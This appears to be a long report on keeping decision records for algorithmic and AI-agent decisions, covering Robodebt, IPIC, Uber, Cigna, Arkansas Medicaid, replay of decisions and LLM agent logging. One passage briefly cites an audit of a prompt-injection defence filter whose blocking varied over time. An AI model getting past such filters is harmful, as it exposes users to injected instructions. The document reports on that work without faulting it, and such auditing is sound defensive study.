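Deloitte finished its report in July 2025 and reissued it in September, after critics found errors that they linked to its use of generative AI. It corrected citations, the reference list and its summary of Deanna Amato's case against the Robodebt scheme. Deloitte maintains that the corrections do not affect its findings. The new version does not give a cause for the errors, but it discloses that the reviewers used tools based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to assess whether the code could be matched to business requirements. The new version is also inconsistent about the caseload, giving about 640,000 as a monthly figure in one place and a quarterly one in another.

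The use of GPT-4o matters because matching code to requirements is similar to the work that produced the table of 368 rules. Deloitte is the only source for that table and for the findings on reverse engineering and version control. The numbers for the three defects are more reliable because they come from DEWR.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation independently supports the central finding that the rules in the system did not match the law. It drew on the two agencies' answers and emails and on the text of the amendment, and it also found that the agencies' checks had missed the mismatch. One passage of the Ombudsman's report summarises Deloitte's conclusions, so that passage is not independent evidence. In its reply to the Ombudsman, DEWR accepted that the system did not adequately translate the law and policy, either in 2018 or after the 2022 changes.

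### What DEWR had repaired by late 2026

DEWR had corrected the three defects by June 2024, but the larger repair was still incomplete in late October 2026. On 26 October, DEWR resumed cancellations for people who do not reconnect within four weeks, and suspensions for people who refuse work. The restart depended on successful system testing, according to Duggan's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, which the department's secretary issued in August 2026.

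DEWR still had no lawful process for the cancellations that the 2022 amendment had made discretionary, so they remained on hold. Duggan expected them to resume in the first quarter of 2027, once safeguards were in place to ensure that people exercise the discretion where the law requires it.

The department and Services Australia had agreed a protocol on their roles when legislation changes, which addresses the confusion of 2021. DEWR was still testing and mapping every process that could affect a payment. A set of digital safeguards required by the 2022 law was still in draft. Deloitte had recommended a register linking law and policy to business rules and system logic, and suggested allowing three to six months for it. Neither Duggan's statement nor DEWR's October update reports that one exists.

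By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received compensation totalling 872,963.80 dollars, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The Ombudsman found the approach to compensation unfair, partly because people who wanted to claim further losses had to retrieve old information themselves.

### The cost of versioning an old system

An agency with an old system could reasonably object that it cannot afford this. DEWR's staff told Deloitte that limited budgets made them postpone fixing known defects that didn't affect payments. The Point (2026) reports that the government has since announced 44 million dollars for the framework, largely for human decision-makers. DEWR acknowledged in an internal 2025 briefing that nobody had yet fully worked out the cost of putting things right.

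The objection is strongest for past decisions. If nobody kept the old code and the people who wrote it have left, trying to recover the rules in force in 2019 may take months and still fail. Deloitte allowed 12 to 18 months just to improve how past laws, policies and settings are preserved.

Identifying the logic of future decisions is much cheaper. An agency can compute a hash of the whole installed program each time it releases a new version, even if nobody fully understands the code. Adding the 64-character hash to 640,000 records a month would take up about 41 megabytes a month. The agency also has to archive each release and its settings, which costs more but doesn't require rewriting the system. Reviewers could then establish which program decided a case, and the agency could leave the expensive work of explaining that program until somebody needs the explanation.

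Linking rules to the law takes more labour because people have to read both, but Deloitte made a first pass through 368 rules during a review of about six months. An agency could begin with the rules that reduce or stop payments. A DEWR document that Deloitte examined provides a manageable starting list of 41 key decisions in the system, 30 of them made entirely by software.

Some old rules will turn out to have no known authority. The register should list their authority as unknown, as with the source of an unexplained fraud flag.

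## What people did in the decision

Anna Berg's bank can now show which values and which program put the word "refuse" on a screen. User 317 then pressed "confirm", and the bank calls the result a human decision. When the ombudsman asks what user 317 contributed, the bank can provide only the user's account number, which button was pressed and when.

The human part of a decision record covers who acted, their authority and training, what the screen showed them, what else they consulted, how long they took, and what they changed and why. The table's middle column lists what the bank has for Berg, and the last column lists what it might have had if the officer had examined the case.

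| Item | Record of a click | Evidence of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | User 317 | The name and role of the officer using the account |
| Authority | The account can press "confirm" | The officer may overrule the software on loans up to 10,000 euros |
| Training | No entry | A course in March on the score's limits and on mismatched credit files |
| What the screen showed | "Refuse" | The score, the threshold and both dates of birth |
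| What else the officer consulted | No entry | The bureau's file, opened at 14:02:31; a call to Berg at 14:10 |
| Time | Opened 14:02:10, confirmed 14:02:19 | Open from 14:02:10 to 14:16:40, with no other case handled meanwhile |
| What changed | Nothing | "Refuse" became "on hold" |
| Reason | No entry | "File gives 1968, form gives 1991. Asked bureau to check." |

The last column doesn't prove that the officer thought about the case, since people can open a file without reading it. The officer's written reason comes closest, because the software did not supply the detail about 1968 and 1991, and a reviewer can check it. "I agree with the score" would fit any applicant, but only someone who had compared the two documents could have written that detail.

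A record of the screen also helps a reviewer decide where the fault lies. If the screen showed user 317 both dates of birth, the officer missed the mismatch. If the bureau's date was three menus away, the people who designed the screen share the blame. The bank can store the layout version and the values displayed instead of a picture of every screen.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), looks for much the same facts. In March 2026 it published draft guidance on when human involvement in a decision is meaningful. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* summarises the conditions: the reviewer must act while the outcome can still change, have the power to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that designing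 the system does not count, because it happens before there is any case to decide. An organisation that kept only the middle column could not show that it had met any of these conditions.

### Reasons for rejecting, none for accepting

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC, to recommend what its staff should do next about people who may have no right to stay. It might recommend preparing someone's removal or passing their details to another government department. The International Bar Association's *AI, digitalisation and the UK immigration system* reports that IPIC manages the cases of roughly 41,000 people. It calls the tool AI-powered, but the Home Office describes a set of fixed business rules with no training on data.

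The campaign group Privacy International spent a year obtaining IPIC's training manuals from the Home Office, which blacked out many passages. According to the group's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a caseworker who receives a recommendation sees a screen with tabs for personal details, documents, barriers to removal, harm, family status and vulnerability. The caseworker can accept or reject the recommendation and, in most versions, can also put it on hold.

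To reject a recommendation, the caseworker has to choose a reason from a menu, while accepting one requires no reason. For removals, a caseworker who rejects a recommendation also has to update other Home Office systems so that the tool does not recommend the same person again. In several versions, a caseworker has 20 days to change a rejection but only five to change an acceptance. Privacy International calls these features "design nudges" towards acceptance. The time limits may exist because an accepted case has to move on to the next step, but a tired official with a backlog will still notice that accepting takes less work.

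According to the manuals, the Home Office wants reasons for rejections because they help it find faults in the rules and the data. The design makes sense for that purpose, since a rejection suggests that the tool got something wrong. But it does little for the person whose removal an official has agreed to prepare. That person needs the reason for the acceptance, which officials are not asked to give on the form.

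Few details of each decision remain afterwards. Staff can search for a person and find the recommended action, whether a caseworker accepted it, and the date. According to the Home Office's data protection assessment, the department keeps the recommendation for at least five years but deletes the other personal data that IPIC processed. A reviewer four years later might therefore learn that a caseworker accepted a recommendation, but have to look for the facts behind it in other databases that have changed since.

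Duncan Lewis, a firm of solicitors, searched for mentions of IPIC in the files that the Home Office had released to its clients. In a statement that Privacy International (2025) published with its complaint, the firm's Jeremy Bloom criticised the lack of detail in these records and said that officials sometimes accepted recommendations without giving reasons. The extracts are redacted in the public version of the complaint, so outsiders can't tell how many files the firm searched or how often officials gave no reason. This was probably not rare, since officials are not asked for one on the form.

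An internal evaluation of IPIC's pilot noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier systems. That could mean the recommendations were better or that officials checked them less. The evaluators might have been able to tell which if they had had the officials' reasons for a sample of the acceptances.

### The Home Office's answer

The Home Office says that IPIC only makes recommendations. In a freedom of information dispute, it told the regulator, the ICO, that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant. It also said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, which staff still have to enter in the main casework systems. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) accepted this account and let the Home Office withhold the remaining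 passages, on the ground that people could use them to evade immigration controls.

That decision concerned what the Home Office had to publish, and the ICO did not examine case files to see what the reviews consisted of. The Home Office's best argument concerns the second step, when officials enter an action in the casework system. If they recorded their own grounds at that point, the missing reason would be in that system. A rule could require officials to record it there, with a link to the recommendation.

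Privacy International formally complained to the ICO on 18 August 2025. It argued, among other things, that the human review was too weak to count as meaningful, since the manuals tell caseworkers to check the databases but not what to look for or how to weigh it. A lawful decision to detain someone, for instance, depends on how soon removal is possible, the risk to the public and the person's vulnerabilities. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the claims. Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), lists no ruling. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* describes a later reprimand, but it concerned inaccurate data in a border watchlist system called Helios.

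### A reason that the software wrote

The complaint also covers a second tool, which shows that a file can contain a reason without being evidence of judgement. The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool helped officials review every three months whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. It could recommend keeping the tag or switching to a handheld tracker with a fingerprint scanner, but not ending the tracking.

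A caseworker filled in a form, and the tool then produced the review document. For a switch of device, the document's standard text included the words "I have decided it is proportionate". Under the manual, caseworkers had to add this text by hand if the tool failed to produce it. A tribunal would read the sentence as an official's own assessment of one person's case, although it was in the manual before anyone had opened that case.

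The bank could avoid this problem by recording the origin of every passage in an officer's reasons. For example, the entry "Template 4, unedited" accurately describes a passage the officer took from a template without changes. If the officer has changed the template, the record can mark the words the officer typed.

Privacy International also points out that the Home Office ended the tracking altogether in only 0.9 per cent, or about 16, of the 1,768 reviews it carried out between 22 May and 14 August 2023. This is consistent with officials seldom looking beyond the two options on offer. But the tool applied only to people whom the law generally requires the Home Office to track, such as those facing deportation after a conviction, so the rate would have been low even if officials had reviewed each case carefully. If officials had written their reasons in the individual files, those reasons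 could have shown which explanation was right.

The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023. In a May 2024 letter, however, it told a tag wearer's lawyers that staff had entered his details in an unnamed "support tool" at his review. The date of that review is redacted in the public version of the complaint, so readers can't tell from the letter whether the Home Office was still using the tool. A file that recorded the tool's name and version would have settled this.

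### Uber's two reviewers

A court in Amsterdam had to decide what evidence a company must produce to show that people took part in a decision. Uber had shut four drivers out of its app for alleged fraud, which ended their work for the company. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions this serious if they are based solely on automated processing.

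BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* sets out the two-stage process that Uber described. Software first used dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. Two members of a risk team then made the decision, and internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's findings.

In March 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted that Uber's employees had made the decisions. In April 2023 the court of appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers. Fountain Court Chambers, whose member Jacob Turner advised the drivers' side, quotes the appeal court's view that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act".

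The court of appeal did not find that the two employees were imaginary. It found that Uber had not shown what they did. These facts were missing:

- how the employees had influenced the outcome in each case
- what knowledge or training qualified them to assess it
- whether they had examined all the relevant information
- whether anyone had contacted the driver, or let the driver respond, before the decision.

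Uber's protocols might have covered some of these questions in general terms but, like the procedure manuals that Cobbe and colleagues warn about, they were not evidence of what happened in these drivers' cases. A few lines written by each reviewer at the time might have changed the result, or they might have confirmed that the reviewers only agreed with the software.

The fourth driver's case shows how little can be enough to persuade a court that a human intervened. Uber stated that it had held a personal interview with him before closing his account, and he did not dispute this. The court of appeal found that this made real human intervention sufficiently plausible and ruled against him on this point. It also rejected his claim for information about automated decision-making, although the other three drivers won theirs.

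An interview is good evidence that someone was involved in the decision, because a person conducted it and the driver could have contradicted Uber if it had never taken place. But without notes of what the driver said and how the reviewers assessed it, nobody can tell whether the interview could have saved his account or whether Uber had already decided.

In October 2023, the court ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros in penalties for failing to comply with the April ruling on the missing records, plus 4,000 euros for each further day of noncompliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

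### What nine seconds can prove

Software can record the time spent on a case without asking anyone, which makes it attractive as evidence. User 317 had Berg's case open for nine seconds. If that officer claims to have read the bureau's six-page file in that time, the ombudsman need not believe it.

The best-known example is PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that the news organisation ProPublica reported on in March 2023. The software compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for that test or treatment. If the diagnosis was not on the list, a company doctor signed the denial. ProPublica reported, based on internal figures, that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds.

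The average of 1.2 seconds per denial is strong evidence about the process as a whole. At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending even one minute on each patient's records would have taken 5,000 hours, so the doctors can't have done that for more than a small fraction of them. The average is weaker evidence about any single claim, because a doctor may have spent five minutes on one and signed thousands of others in batches. To judge one claim, a reviewer would need the times recorded for it and the number of other claims the doctor signed with the same click.

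Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx used simple technology to match codes and speed up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that the review denied nobody care because it came after treatment. These points concern how much the decisions mattered. They don't show that a doctor considered the claims, and they suggest that Cigna thought many of them needed no consideration. If so, an accurate record would name the software as the decider.

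Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their legal claims and let others continue. The patients' health plans left decisions on medical necessity to a medical director, and the judge did not accept that Cigna could interpret the plans as letting an algorithm decide. At that stage a court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling did not establish how long any doctor had spent on any insurance claim.

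Someone may have looked at a case even if the recorded time is short, so the time is hard to interpret without the record of the screen. Nine seconds would have been enough to notice that two dates of birth differed if Berg's screen had shown them side by side, but even a much longer review would not have helped if the date was in a file that user 317 never opened. The bank should also add up the time everyone spent with the case open, since a colleague may have studied it that morning and left user 317 only the final click.

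Long times prove even less, because an officer can open a case and go to lunch. If the bank set a minimum of, say, two minutes per refusal, long times would become worthless as evidence, because officers would soon learn to leave the window open while they did something else.

### Whether required reasons become boilerplate

A credit manager could object that requiring officers to write a reason for every case will produce a lot of text but no extra thought, and evidence from the Home Office supports this. When officials disagree with IPIC, its menu of reasons for rejection includes the catch-all "reason not listed". The pilot evaluation found that staff chose this option disproportionately often and recommended changing the list. Officials presumably have a specific reason when they disagree with the tool, so the reasons they record for agreeing would probably be even less informative.

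Writing reasons also takes a lot of time. If the bank decides 5,000 applications a day and each written reason takes 30 seconds, officers would spend about 42 hours a day between them on reasons. Most of these would explain approvals and have no particular reader. If 1,000 of the applications are refused, writing reasons for the refusals alone would take a little over eight hours.

This suggests a better rule than IPIC's. The duty to give a reason should depend on how the decision affects the person, not on whether the official disagrees with the software. An official who confirms a refusal would then have to write as much as one who overturns an approval, so officials could no longer avoid paperwork by following the software.

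The wording of the question also matters. "Why do you agree?" is likely to get the answer "score above threshold", which the record already contains. To answer "Whose date of birth is on the credit file?", an officer has to look at the file, which takes a few seconds. The bank can then check the answer automatically against the form. Such questions catch only the errors that someone has thought of, so the officer also needs an optional box for anything else, which the bank should expect to be empty most of the time.

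Some experimental evidence suggests that accountability makes people check software more carefully. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid. Holding them accountable for other things, such as response time, did not have this effect. However, the students expected somebody to judge their work, and caseworkers would have no reason to expect this if nobody read the reasons they selected from a menu. The finding therefore supports asking caseworkers for reasons if managers examine some of them. It also suggests that organisations that measure caseworkers mainly by speed may not see the same reduction in errors.

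In one part of IPIC, Home Office staff already check a sample of 100 cases a month to see whether the rules have worked. They do this before the department shares people's data with other departments. The manual also tells managers to alert the team responsible for the rules if caseworkers reject too many recommendations. A manager worried about rubber-stamping would want a similar alert when caseworkers accept many recommendations in a row.

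Employers may need such checks as well. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on voluntary talks with more than 30 employers, concludes that many who use automated recruitment are probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement. It adds that employers who do involve people must do so for every candidate at the same stage. If a company's recruiters read only the applications that the software shortlisted, the company would have records of human judgement only for those applicants.

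Berg's bank could test its officers by planting fictional applications with mismatched credit files among the real ones. If it planted 50 in a month and the officers stopped six, the ombudsman still wouldn't know what user 317 was thinking on 12 May, but would have good reason to give the click on "confirm" very little weight.

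## Running the decision again

Anna Berg's bank offers to "run her application again". This could mean a replay, in which the bank runs its software of 12 May on the inputs of 12 May to see whether it refuses her again, or a fresh decision, in which today's software assesses today's data. Both differ from a reconstruction, in which the ombudsman works out from the records how the bank reached its decision, without running any software.

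A new decision may get Berg her loan, but it doesn't show whether the refusal in May was a mistake, which she may need to prove to get her card limit back.

Results from a mixture of old and new are easy to misread. Say the engineers did raise the cutoff for a missed payment from 30 to 60 days in July, and the two payments in the stranger's file were 45 days late. Running each version of the software on each credit file gives four scores:

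| | The stranger's file, used in May | Berg's own file |
|---|---|---|
| Software of 12 May | 0.64, refuse (replay) | 0.35, approve |
| Software in August | 0.38, approve | 0.35, approve (fresh decision) |

The top row shows that the wrong file caused the refusal. An ombudsman who saw only the 0.38 might blame the old software and not notice that the wrong file had been used.

The meaning of "exact" replay needs checking, because two papers on the same tool use the word differently. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a tool for recording the work of AI agents, defines an "exact" replay as running the task again with the same model, data and software environment. A second paper, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), appeared a month later and lists an "exact" mode that runs nothing and only reports whether the record meets the conditions for an exact replay.

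### What a replay needs

| Item | What can go wrong in Berg's case without it |
|---|---|
| Snapshot of the inputs | The software reads her corrected entry and approves her |
| Archived model, code, rules and settings | The July code ignores the late payments |
| The same versions of software libraries | A newer library rounds numbers or handles blanks differently |
| Random seeds | A step that involves chance turns out differently |
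| Saved answers from outside services | The bureau sends whatever file it holds now |
| Anything carried over from earlier cases | A daily lending limit has more or less room left |

A seed is the starting number for a generator of random-looking numbers, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. The bank would need the seed if its software picked, say, one application in 50 at random for extra checks.

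Using saved answers also keeps a replay from affecting the real world. In an example from *DNative-Twin* (2026), a company replays a purchasing decision using the recorded supplier alert, policy and budget, without placing another order. Berg's bank likewise must avoid sending her a second refusal letter. But a replay that uses a saved answer tests only the steps after it. Replaying the decision with file 5590 can't show whether the bureau would send that file again.

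The last row of the table is easy to overlook. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), an audit of a security filter, found that identical requests got different outcomes depending on when they arrived. One rule blocked some of the first 48 requests and none of the later ones, because part of the filter kept information from one request to the next. A reviewer who replayed a single request on its own might therefore get a different outcome from the original, even with the same software.

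Records can be informative but still useless for replay. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested several ways of keeping 44 records from the development of trading strategies. Keeping only the final outputs preserved 27.6 per cent of the evidence an auditor would want, but no decision could be run again. Another method preserved 43.2 per cent and allowed six partial replays but no complete ones.

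An organisation can look for such gaps before anyone complains. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes a check that reads each record without running anything, rates replay as possible, degraded or impossible, and lists what is missing. If the bank did this on the day of the decision, it could still save a seed or library version it had forgotten to record.

### A score of 0.4998

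A replay can have all of these items and still return a slightly different score. A hypothetical city gives heating grants to people whose need score is at least 0.500. Its software gives Jonas Keller 0.4998 and refuses him. When he complains, the city replays the decision on newer hardware and gets 0.5001, which would have qualified him for the grant.

Rounding can cause this. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. A machine that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 as 100, add another 0.4 and still have 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8 and then 101. In neural networks, the hardware and software determine the order, according to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026). The paper notes that the chip maker Nvidia's documentation for one widely used library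 does not guarantee that results will match exactly across different chip designs.

The same hardware can be very consistent, however. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) ran a language model ten times on each of seven types of graphics processor. Each type produced identical internal values every time, while types with different designs disagreed. The city should therefore try to find a machine of the old type. It might get these results:

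| Run | Hardware | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decision | Old type | 0.4998 | Refuse |
| Ten replays | New type | 0.5001 each time | Grant |
| Ten replays | Old type | 0.4998 each time | Refuse |

The reviewer can conclude that the old hardware produces the stored score from the stored inputs, and that changing the hardware changes the outcome. Neither finding establishes that 0.5001 is the more accurate score, that the city broke its own rule, or that someone tampered with the record. Keller still has a good argument, because nothing about his circumstances distinguishes him from someone who got the grant.

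The size of the gap also helps identify its cause. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just above 0.5 are spaced in steps of about 0.00000006, so a gap of 0.0003 is about 5,000 steps. Rounding errors might add up to that in a large network, but in a small model with 20 features, a different library or setting is a more likely cause. In one common 16-bit format, the steps are about 0.0005, so the same gap is unremarkable. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) found that standard 16-bit arithmetic could not reliably reproduce language models' answers, and used 32-bit runs as its reference.

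Few people are in Keller's position. If the scores of 20,000 applicants were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about six would fall within a gap of 0.0003. *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021) points out that small deviations usually disappear once software turns a score into a category. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which one model answered a yes-or-no question on three different set-ups. The raw scores differed on all three, but the answer changed on only one.

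The city could run its model on whole numbers of a fixed precision for future decisions, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests. Converting the archived model now would not help Keller, because it would create a different model. A simpler remedy is to have an officer look at every score between 0.495 and 0.505. A rounding error at the edges of that band would affect only whether an officer looks at the case.

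### Why a matching result can still be wrong

If the bank's replay returns 0.64 and "refuse", the ombudsman has good evidence that the archived software and inputs are the ones the bank used. But the inputs still include the wrong woman's credit file. A replay repeats any errors in the inputs or the software's rules. Solozobov observes that many logging systems keep enough information to replay a decision but too little to judge whether the process was appropriate.

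Software can reach the same outcome on a rerun without taking the same steps. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes a test that ran a language model three times on a trade record with a negative price. Every run produced a decision to quarantine the record, but only the first included a call to escalate the case to a human. A reviewer should therefore compare the intermediate results as well as the outcome.

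To find a wrong rule, someone has to work out the result independently, using the method the organisation meant to apply. This happened in a dispute over home care in Arkansas.

### The Arkansas home-care hours

Arkansas pays for home care for elderly and disabled people through Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nurses decided how many hours each person got until January 2016, when the state's Department of Human Services gave that task to an algorithm. Nurses still asked more than 280 questions, but software then sorted each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a handout for people in the programme.

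Ethel Jacobs, who was 90 and had dementia, had her weekly Medicaid hours cut from 46 to 35. Davis reports in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* that Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, had his cut from 56 to 32. They sued in May 2016. Ledgerwood won a separate administrative appeal and left the case, and Jacobs's claim went to trial that October.

During the trial, Jacobs's lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked the algorithm's inventor, Brant Fries, to sort a person into a group using an assessment report. Fries went through Jacobs's answers and found that the software had put her in too mild a category (Legal Aid of Arkansas, 2016).

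A replay would not have revealed this error, because the state's software would have made the same faulty calculation from the same answers and returned 35 hours again. Fries could find the mistake because the record of her answers had survived and he knew the intended method. The department's staff could not easily have done so. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, senior officials testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

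The litigation revealed that the software, which an outside vendor had implemented, did not properly account for diabetes or cerebral palsy. The Markup (2020) reports that this reduced the hours of hundreds of people. The vendor accepted that the cerebral palsy problem was its coding error but defended its treatment of diabetes because New York used the same version of the algorithm. Fries told the state that about 19 per cent of beneficiaries had lost hours because of the diabetes omission, but he regarded the choice between versions as marginal and did not call it an error. Whether the diabetes result was wrong depends on which version Arkansas meant to adopt, which rerunning the decision cannot show.

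The AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) attributes part of the fault to the underlying framework, which it says failed to identify the two conditions, and part to coding errors in the software. If so, recalculating cases by the intended method would have caught the coding errors but repeated the framework's flaws.

Experts at the institute's workshop thought testing the outputs at the start could have limited the harm sooner. De Liban found that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Recalculating a small sample of assessments with the version that counted diabetes would have been enough to raise the question of its omission. If the omission affected 19 per cent of people, a random sample of 20 assessments would have had a 98.5 per cent chance of including at least one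 of them.

The courts ruled on how the state had informed people, not on whether the algorithm was right. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas found for Jacobs on notice but against her on the claim that the state lacked ascertainable standards. Ledgerwood and six others then sued in state court, alleging that the new system had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting their hours, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). In May 2018 the trial court barred the Arkansas Department of Human Services from using the method for anyone until it had properly adopted the rule, according to the department's own account of the case.

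According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had used to set the hours for each group. Fries could show that Jacobs belonged in another group, but nobody could use those data to check why that group got the hours it did.

### Changing one input

Once a replay has reproduced the original result, a reviewer can change one value and run the decision again. If the bank changes only Berg's missed payments from 2 to 0 and the score falls from 0.64 to 0.38, those payments determined the software's recommendation. *DNative-Twin* treats the replay as the baseline for such tests and requires a record of each change. Without a matching baseline, the reviewer can't tell whether the changed value or some other difference altered the score.

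Changed-input tests can also expose a missing rule. The Arkansas department could have taken 500 stored assessments, changed "diabetes: no" to "yes" and run them all again. If nobody's hours had changed, the software was probably ignoring the answer. Testing one assessment would not have been enough, because that person's other conditions might already have determined their group. De Liban also claimed that catching pneumonia could reduce someone's hours, which Fries denied. The same kind of test could have shown who was right about the software in use.

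Changing only one value can produce an impossible record, such as one that shows no missed payments but a last missed payment four months ago. The model's score for that record would mean little, so the reviewer has to change linked values together.

Testing one value at a time can also hide a cause. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant both for a score of 0.70 and for having spent only three months in her job, when its rules require six. If both values are wrong, correcting only one leaves her refused. Neither error would seem to matter, although correcting both would get her the loan.

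A reviewer also can't vary a condition that nobody recorded, as *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* notes. Even when the condition was recorded, the software may not use the changed value. *NovaFabric* describes an experimental changed-input mode in which some substitutions alter only the output file and never reach the new run, so an important input could appear to have no effect. The test shows what the software would have recommended, but the bank can't test how the officer, user 317, would have responded. The officer might have confirmed that recommendation too.

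### When nobody can replay the decision

Archiving every version may be disproportionate because someone has to keep the old versions working after their libraries develop security holes, their licences expire and the hardware they run on becomes unavailable. That work is hard to justify for minor decisions, such as those about parking permits. The storage itself is affordable. A bank that released new software every week and kept 2 gigabytes each time would have about 624 gigabytes after six years.

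A record can instead state why nobody can reproduce the decision. Brandes argues that a reader who knows a person exercised judgement is better placed than one who assumes software calculated the answer. The record must name the part that nobody can repeat. A reviewer can investigate "The supplier deleted model 3.2 on 1 July" but not "replay unavailable".

This alternative works best for decisions that a person can recalculate. Fries needed only Jacobs's answers and the method, not a copy of the state's software. For a fixed set of rules, a clear written version may be more useful than an archived program that nobody understands. With a trained model like the bank's, it may be impractical to recalculate the score by hand, and nobody can test the score again if the bank deletes the model. The case for keeping the model is therefore much stronger, at least while people can still challenge its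 decisions.

A stated reason for not rerunning a decision may also fail to satisfy a court. Houston's school district used scores from a private company, SAS, to decide which teachers to dismiss. The district conceded that teachers could not replicate their own scores, according to a case summary by Midpage. In an explanation reproduced by Ravitch (2017), the district said it would not recalculate one teacher's score because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers' due process claim proceed. The judge noted that anything from data-entry mistakes to faults in the code could make a score wrong, as Courthouse News reports.

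The risk of changing other teachers' scores was a reason not to correct one score in isolation, but it didn't apply to a replay. Running the same program on the same data for the whole district should leave every score unchanged, though the district would still have had to pay for the replay.

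## Decisions made by language models and agents

Anna Berg got her loan in August. In October she asks the bank to pause her repayments for three months while she recovers from an operation. The bank gives the request to an agent, a language model that software runs repeatedly so it can look things up and take actions as well as write text. The agent searches the bank's policy library, checks her account and recommends refusing the request, because the policy requires six repayments and she has made two. An officer confirms the refusal, and Berg receives a letter that the model wrote.

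The scoring model that assessed her in May took a fixed list of features. A language model takes any text, so her spelling or a remark about her son could influence the result. The bank gives the language model its rules as written instructions, and there may be no score to compare with a threshold. The agent also chooses its own steps, and might check one customer's sick note but not another's. In *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, Alnasir (2026) points out that a record showing that one step followed another does not explain why the software took that branch. Alnasir says the record should include at least the model version, the input, the rule or threshold, and the resulting branch.

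A reviewer has to check different things depending on the model's role. If the model only drafts the decision letter, the reasons in the letter may differ from those behind the decision. If it recommends an outcome, the reviewer also has to check what the officer contributed. If it makes the decision itself, the record has to show who authorised the software to act.

### What the bank has to capture

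| Item | What to store | What a reviewer might otherwise miss |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The full text and its version | Someone added "if in doubt, refuse" in September |
| Prompt | Everything the software sent to the model, each time | The software cut Berg's second message to save space |
| Retrieved documents | The search query, and each passage as it then stood | The policy page was out of date |
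| Tool calls | The tool, the request, the result and any error | The account lookup failed and the model guessed |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, seed and length limit | The settings left the answer partly to chance |
| Model | Provider, exact version and any identifying code returned | The provider changed the model but kept its name |
| Safety filters | Their version, and what they blocked or altered | A filter removed the description of her operation |
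| Final action | What the software did, and on whose authority | The model suggested asking an officer, but the software sent a refusal |

In Berg's case, the search tool retrieved an outdated page. On 1 October the bank dropped the six-repayment requirement for customers who are ill, but the tool still returned the September page. Somebody updated the tool before Berg complained, so an ombudsman who repeated the search would find the exception and might conclude that the model had invented the requirement. The stored passage shows that the model accurately followed the old page.

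Full prompts take up more space than feature values. An agent typically resends the whole conversation at every step, and in the tool-use tasks in *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), it sent about ten requests per task. If each request contains 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), one decision takes up roughly 320 kilobytes, and 5,000 decisions a day take up 1.6 gigabytes. The bank could store only what each request added, but then the record would not show what text the software had cut.

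*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for security teams at financial institutions in which records point to material rather than copy it, where feasible. In one example, an agent concludes with a confidence of 0.71 that an email asking for a transfer of 184,000 euros probably comes from someone impersonating a client. It recommends holding the payment and refers the case to a human. The record lists the tool calls and points to the email, a security alert and a profile of how the client usually writes. If the client did send the email, a reviewer will need that profile as it stood when the agent read it.

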